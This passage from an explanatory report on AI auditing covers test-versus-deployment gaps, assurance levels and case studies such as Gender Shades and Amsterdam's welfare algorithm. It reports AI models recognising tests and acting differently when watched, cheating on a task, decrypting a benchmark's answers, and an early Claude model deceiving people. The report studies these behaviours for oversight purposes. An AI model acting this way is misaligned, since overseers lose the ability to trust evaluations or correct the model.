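Auditors also have to assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have been catching up with American ones in this respect.

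The ability to spot a test when asked doesn't show that a model thinks about the matter unprompted or acts on it. The evidence about behaviour is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A correct description moved them one way and an incorrect one moved them the other.
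- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the post calls it very tentative.

The tests made models look worse than they are in the first study, but a model that knew about the test looked better in the second, so an auditor can't correct for the effect by marking every result down by a fixed amount. The developers' own reports don't settle the matter either. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested influenced a choice Claude Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the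 effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, another commentary, reports that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, could not get meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised the tests too often. Apollo was right not to give a verdict, but a reader who knew only that Apollo had tested the model might have been reassured.

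The auditor's identity can also affect the results. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned who seemed to be asking in their written reasoning. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder for auditors to spot.

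Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that checking random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems before they happen. Both are right, and an auditor would want tests before release and samples of real use afterwards. Only the developer or the deployer can supply those samples. Until auditors can compare the samples with the test results, they should follow *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which argues for narrowing any safety claim once a model is known to behave differently under test. For example, an auditor could report that the model refused certain requests in the tests, but not that it refuses them in general.

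### Tests that measure something else

A test can also fail because it doesn't measure what its name suggests. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Answers also leak onto the public web, where a model can find them while searching. A high score may then reflect an ability to find the answer key rather than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

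Auditors of ordinary systems more often test the wrong part. If they tested only the hiring tool's language model, they would miss failures in how the tool's parts work together, such as the program that converts CVs to text dropping the second page. They would also miss failures in how people use the tool, such as recruiters treating a score of 60 as a pass mark, and in how it works with another AI system, such as scores drifting when the rented language model changes.

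In an August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues looked for audits of these connections and found that the field still consists mostly of plans. Only 26 of the 58 documents used the word "auditor", often without giving the auditor's position or qualifications, so in more than half it was unclear who was supposed to be in charge. The system's own developers took part in 27 of the audits. Only six documents covered whether connected parts were compatible, and four covered whether anyone had clear authority over the system's decisions.

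Some of the documents presented a narrow test as a broad one. In one case, researchers said they were auditing systems that detect skin cancer, but measured only the accuracy of the underlying models. A clinic would not learn from that audit what happens when a nurse takes a blurred photograph. Davis and colleagues did their searches in November 2024, so they missed two years of fast-moving work, including most of what outsiders have done at frontier developers.

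Genuine evidence can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service whose software stopped reading any web page after about 8 million bytes. Its records were authentic and unaltered, but some covered only the first part of a page. An auditor of the hiring tool could be misled in the same way by a log that records the applicants the tool scored but omits those whose files it failed to open. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state what it covers and what it excludes.

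### Audits that go out of date

If the provider of the hiring tool updates it every month and the audit takes six weeks, the report will be out of date when it appears. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding expire automatically when a condition it depends on stops being true. An auditor might then only occasionally examine how a company makes decisions, but review a model after each release or serious incident and use software to watch for daily changes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment inside frontier developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

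That is much better than an annual report, but it costs more and ties the auditor more closely to the company. An auditor also needs a way to confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest a statistical "signature", a pattern in the model's outputs that the auditor can compare with the public version's.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much an audit of a frontier developer could have found. The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates are based on how things looked in January 2026.

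| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company did what it said, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
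| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company's claims are very likely true | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. For the developer that promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 90% on a virology test, an AAL-1 auditor would run some of its own tests on the new model and largely accept the company's account of the rest. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read the records of the decision to release the model. It could catch a company that had reported only its best results, but not one that hid a second, more dangerous model.

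To find the secret model, the auditor would need AAL-3, which would let it examine any part of the company and account for the computing power behind every large training run. The audit would also need funding from outside the company. AAL-4 is for cases where even the records used at AAL-3 might be false. Auditors would arrive at short notice, inspect the hardware and work in several separate teams, much as inspectors do under arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues think governments might want this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

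In January 2026, they thought that current practice reached AAL-1 at most and that AAL-2 was a realistic near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and the dates in the table depended on large investments starting soon. METR's work inside Anthropic since October has some features of AAL-2, such as access to private risk reports, but METR's six people have not covered the whole company.

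The levels would help readers most when an audit sounds more thorough than it was. "We found no evidence that the model can assist with cyberattacks" is weak evidence of safety after three weeks of black-box tests, but much stronger after two years with full access. Illinois's act doesn't require auditors to give a grade, but it does require them to list their methods and the kinds of information they saw, so a careful reader could work out roughly which level an audit reached.

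## Do assessments and audits make AI systems safer or fairer?

Audits often find faults in AI systems and sometimes get them fixed, but there is very little evidence on whether fewer people come to harm as a result. In the clearest before-and-after study, from 2019, three companies greatly reduced the errors in their face-analysis software after researchers publicised those errors. But that study counted errors on test photographs, and no study of AI audits appears to have compared the harm done by audited and unaudited systems. The Gujarat experiment on factory audits measured real pollution, but it compared two kinds of audit and included no unaudited factories.

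For an audit of the hiring tool to help anyone, the auditor has to find that it gives women lower scores, the provider has to correct it, and the hospital group has to start interviewing good nurses it used to turn away. Any of these steps can fail. The provider may retrain the tool so that it does well on the auditor's CVs but not on real ones, or recruiters may keep choosing the same people whatever the scores are.

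### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Their study, Gender Shades, found that the software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results privately that December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

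For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that Gender Shades had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
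| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, which cut error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Three rivals are unlikely to have reduced the same fault this much by coincidence.

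The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The researchers also chose the companies themselves, and there were only five. Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades even though the paper didn't name it, so the audit had affected it too.

IBM's case shows why someone outside the company should test a fix. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

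The companies may also have fixed only what the auditors measured. *Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up study, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing people's sex, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. In 2019, NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. False matches, which can lead the police to the wrong person, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

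In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to the police for the time being. Those decisions may have prevented some wrongful arrests, but they came during mass protests over racism and policing, so it's impossible to say how much the audit influenced them.

### A health-care algorithm and its missing sequel

American hospitals use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, used data on almost 50,000 patients at a large hospital to examine one widely used product. Patients whose risk scores were in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal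 scores, the share of qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software used future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. So even when the software predicted costs accurately, it underestimated how sick Black patients were.

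An earlier outside review used the wrong measure. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading products, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. The software looked fair on that measure because Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked unpaid with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a future release.

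Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, from a division of UnitedHealth, and reports that New York regulators told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the model predicted costs very well, as it was designed to do. No public account appears to confirm that hospitals received the corrected version or that more Black patients got help. The 84% figure comes from a test of a prototype, though people often cite it as a success for auditing.

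### How often audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. It concludes that audits leading to results such as a redesign, a recall or a ban are "fairly uncommon", but doesn't give a percentage. It was often unclear what academic audits had achieved, partly because effects can take years to appear.

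In a review by Birhane and colleagues, journalists' audits had the most visible effects. For example, reporting by ProPublica and The Markup helped to end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. But the review can't show which kind of auditor achieves more with the same system. For journalism, it looked at two of the most prominent news organisations in the field, which often start from a tip-off that something is wrong. Hired auditors may examine many systems that have no serious fault, and they usually keep the results private, so outsiders can't count the fixes that follow.

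The research gives better evidence on why audits fail than on whether they make AI systems safer or fairer. Many academic papers measure a bias without recommending that anyone in particular act on it. Audits achieved more when they named a product, made specific demands and reached somebody with power over the company. HireVue commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its hiring tools, and HireVue set the audit's scope. The company later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

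Even a successful challenge to an algorithm can come late. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to get rid of harmful algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded. The researchers picked well-documented cases, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed in general. Most of the 24 systems were already in use when their owners gave them up. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and the state dropped it three years later, after a court had ruled against it.

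Researchers rarely go back to check what happened after an audit. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most audits are still done only once. Some newer studies do repeat them. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers queried five providers' language models 248,400 times, in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, to test whether the models preferred some company founders to others. They argue that until the effect of model changes is better understood, a fairness result is good evidence only for the day it was collected. This kind of study can show whether a result lasts, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is better off.

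### What public bodies did with the results

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, an AI system it had built to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate, because the city's own tests went badly. The city wanted people from different groups to face the same risk of a needless investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), in the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight the training data gave to each group, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared.

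The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Smart Check. A council that represented welfare recipients called for the city to drop it. In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at picking the right people to flag. Journalists later found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

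The head of social affairs ended the pilot that November, although the project's staff wanted about another year to improve the model. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The approvals did not prevent the failure, but officials had decided in advance to compare the system with their caseworkers, and the live trial revealed the failure before the city relied on the system. It is less clear that applicants are now treated fairly. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, and its own analysis found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

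Other Dutch agencies went ahead despite a warning or acted too late to prevent harm. The agency that houses asylum seekers piloted GeoMatch, an algorithm that helps decide where refugees should settle. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that it did so even though a confidential assessment had warned of "a high risk of discrimination" because some variables were related to ethnicity. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an algorithm used to check student grants. After audits showed that it had already discriminated, the government provided €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

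The same paper describes one of the few cases in which a fix clearly removed the problem. Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and both outsiders and its own staff found that the algorithm favoured white faces. Twitter stopped using it for most previews and showed the whole picture instead, which was easy because the company lost little by doing so.

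### Fixes to frontier models

Outside testing of frontier models has led developers to fix several faults, mostly specific weaknesses in a model's safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. An attacker could have used them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said Britain's AI Security Institute had submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

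Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found a general method of disguising harmful requests to get past its safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

Releases that outsiders delayed are harder to find. The closest case is Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025 and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and released a later version that it considered much improved. However, Anthropic's staff had noticed similar behaviour in the early version, so they might have made the same changes without Apollo.

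These accounts show that outside testing can find faults that developers have missed, but developers wrote most of the accounts and may prefer to publicise faults they have already fixed. Security flaws are also embarrassing and often easy to repair, so the company and the tester both want them fixed. There is much less evidence of what happens when a fix would cause months of delay. Nor has anyone measured whether attackers did less damage after the fixes.

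### Can an audit do harm by giving false comfort?

Suppose the hospital group planned to test the hiring tool on last year's applicants, but cancels the test because the provider has an audit report. If the audit was poor, the nurses may be worse off than with no audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term **audit-washing** for audits that powerful organisations use to look accountable without being so. Trusting a weak audit too much can cause the same harm, even if nobody has bad intentions.

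Some of the best evidence comes from American courts. Forensic laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and each laboratory must first run its own tests of the software. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared five reports of such tests with the national standard, which is meant to make laboratories restrict their use of the software where it performs badly. All five reports could count as compliant even though none set such limits, because the standard often requires a laboratory only to "address" or "consider" a subject. One federal court counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the software's results.

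An audit can also give false reassurance if it checks only overall totals. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired. That difference was not statistically significant, so a check of the totals would have raised no concern. When the researchers followed people through the whole process, they found five disparities. For example, the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs, both below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark.

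However, neither study shows that the audits increased harm. Jin and colleagues don't claim that anyone went to prison because of a compliant report, and without the standard, judges might have relied on the software company's own assurances. They also cite two cases in which courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In those cases, an assessment with clear limits protected the defendants. Outsiders could also see what was missing from the laboratories' reports because the laboratories had published them.

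Weak audits can make a system look better than it is, but nobody has measured how often this makes buyers, judges or regulators less careful. The danger is probably greatest when people see only a seal or a one-line verdict. A report that lists what the auditor did not test gives a buyer, such as a hospital group, a reason to run its own test.

### A study that could settle the matter

A government could learn much more by introducing a new audit duty in stages. Suppose a state wanted bias audits at 400 large employers that use hiring software. It could draw lots to choose 200 that must start at once, while the others start two years later. From the beginning, all 400 would send the state each applicant's score and the result of the application. Any difference between the two groups would probably be due to the audits, because chance alone decided who went first.

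The researchers would need a measure of harm that the auditors didn't produce. They could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Suppose employers invite 20% of the men and 16% of the women to interview, and audits halve that gap to two points. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of applications needed from each sex in each group of employers is about:

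*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.60 / 0.02² ≈ 11,800

The 0.60 is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the four interview rates, and 0.02 is the change to be detected. The total is about 47,000 applications, or 118 per employer. The exact number would depend on how much employers differ and how closely the results within each pair are related. So many invented applications would waste recruiters' time and might alert them to the study. It would be more practical to run most of the test CVs directly through the software and use the employers' real records to see who was interviewed and hired.

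The same study could test whether audit reports give recruiters false comfort. The researchers could show the report to a random half of the recruiters at the audited employers and see whether that half overruled the software less often than the other half.

Employers in both groups may buy the same tool. If its provider corrects it after the first audits, applicants to the second group benefit too, and the study would underestimate the effect. The state could draw lots among products instead, but there are far fewer products than employers. If there are too few auditors for every employer to start at once, a lottery is a fair way to decide who waits, though some people would object that applicants to the second group have to wait two years for protection.

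The EU is missing the chance to compare AI systems that are subject to its duties with similar systems that are not, because the duties for new Annex III systems all begin on the same day in December 2027. Exempt older systems make a poor comparison group, since companies can choose to launch early to avoid an assessment. Regulators could still record how Annex III systems perform before that date as a baseline.

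There are too few frontier developers to test audits by randomly choosing which companies to audit, and catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure of success. But researchers could randomly choose which procedures to audit within a company. If a developer had 20 safety procedures, an outside auditor could examine ten chosen at random, and a separate team could inspect all 20 a year later without knowing which ten the auditor had examined. If the audited procedures worked no better than the rest, the audit probably did little good.
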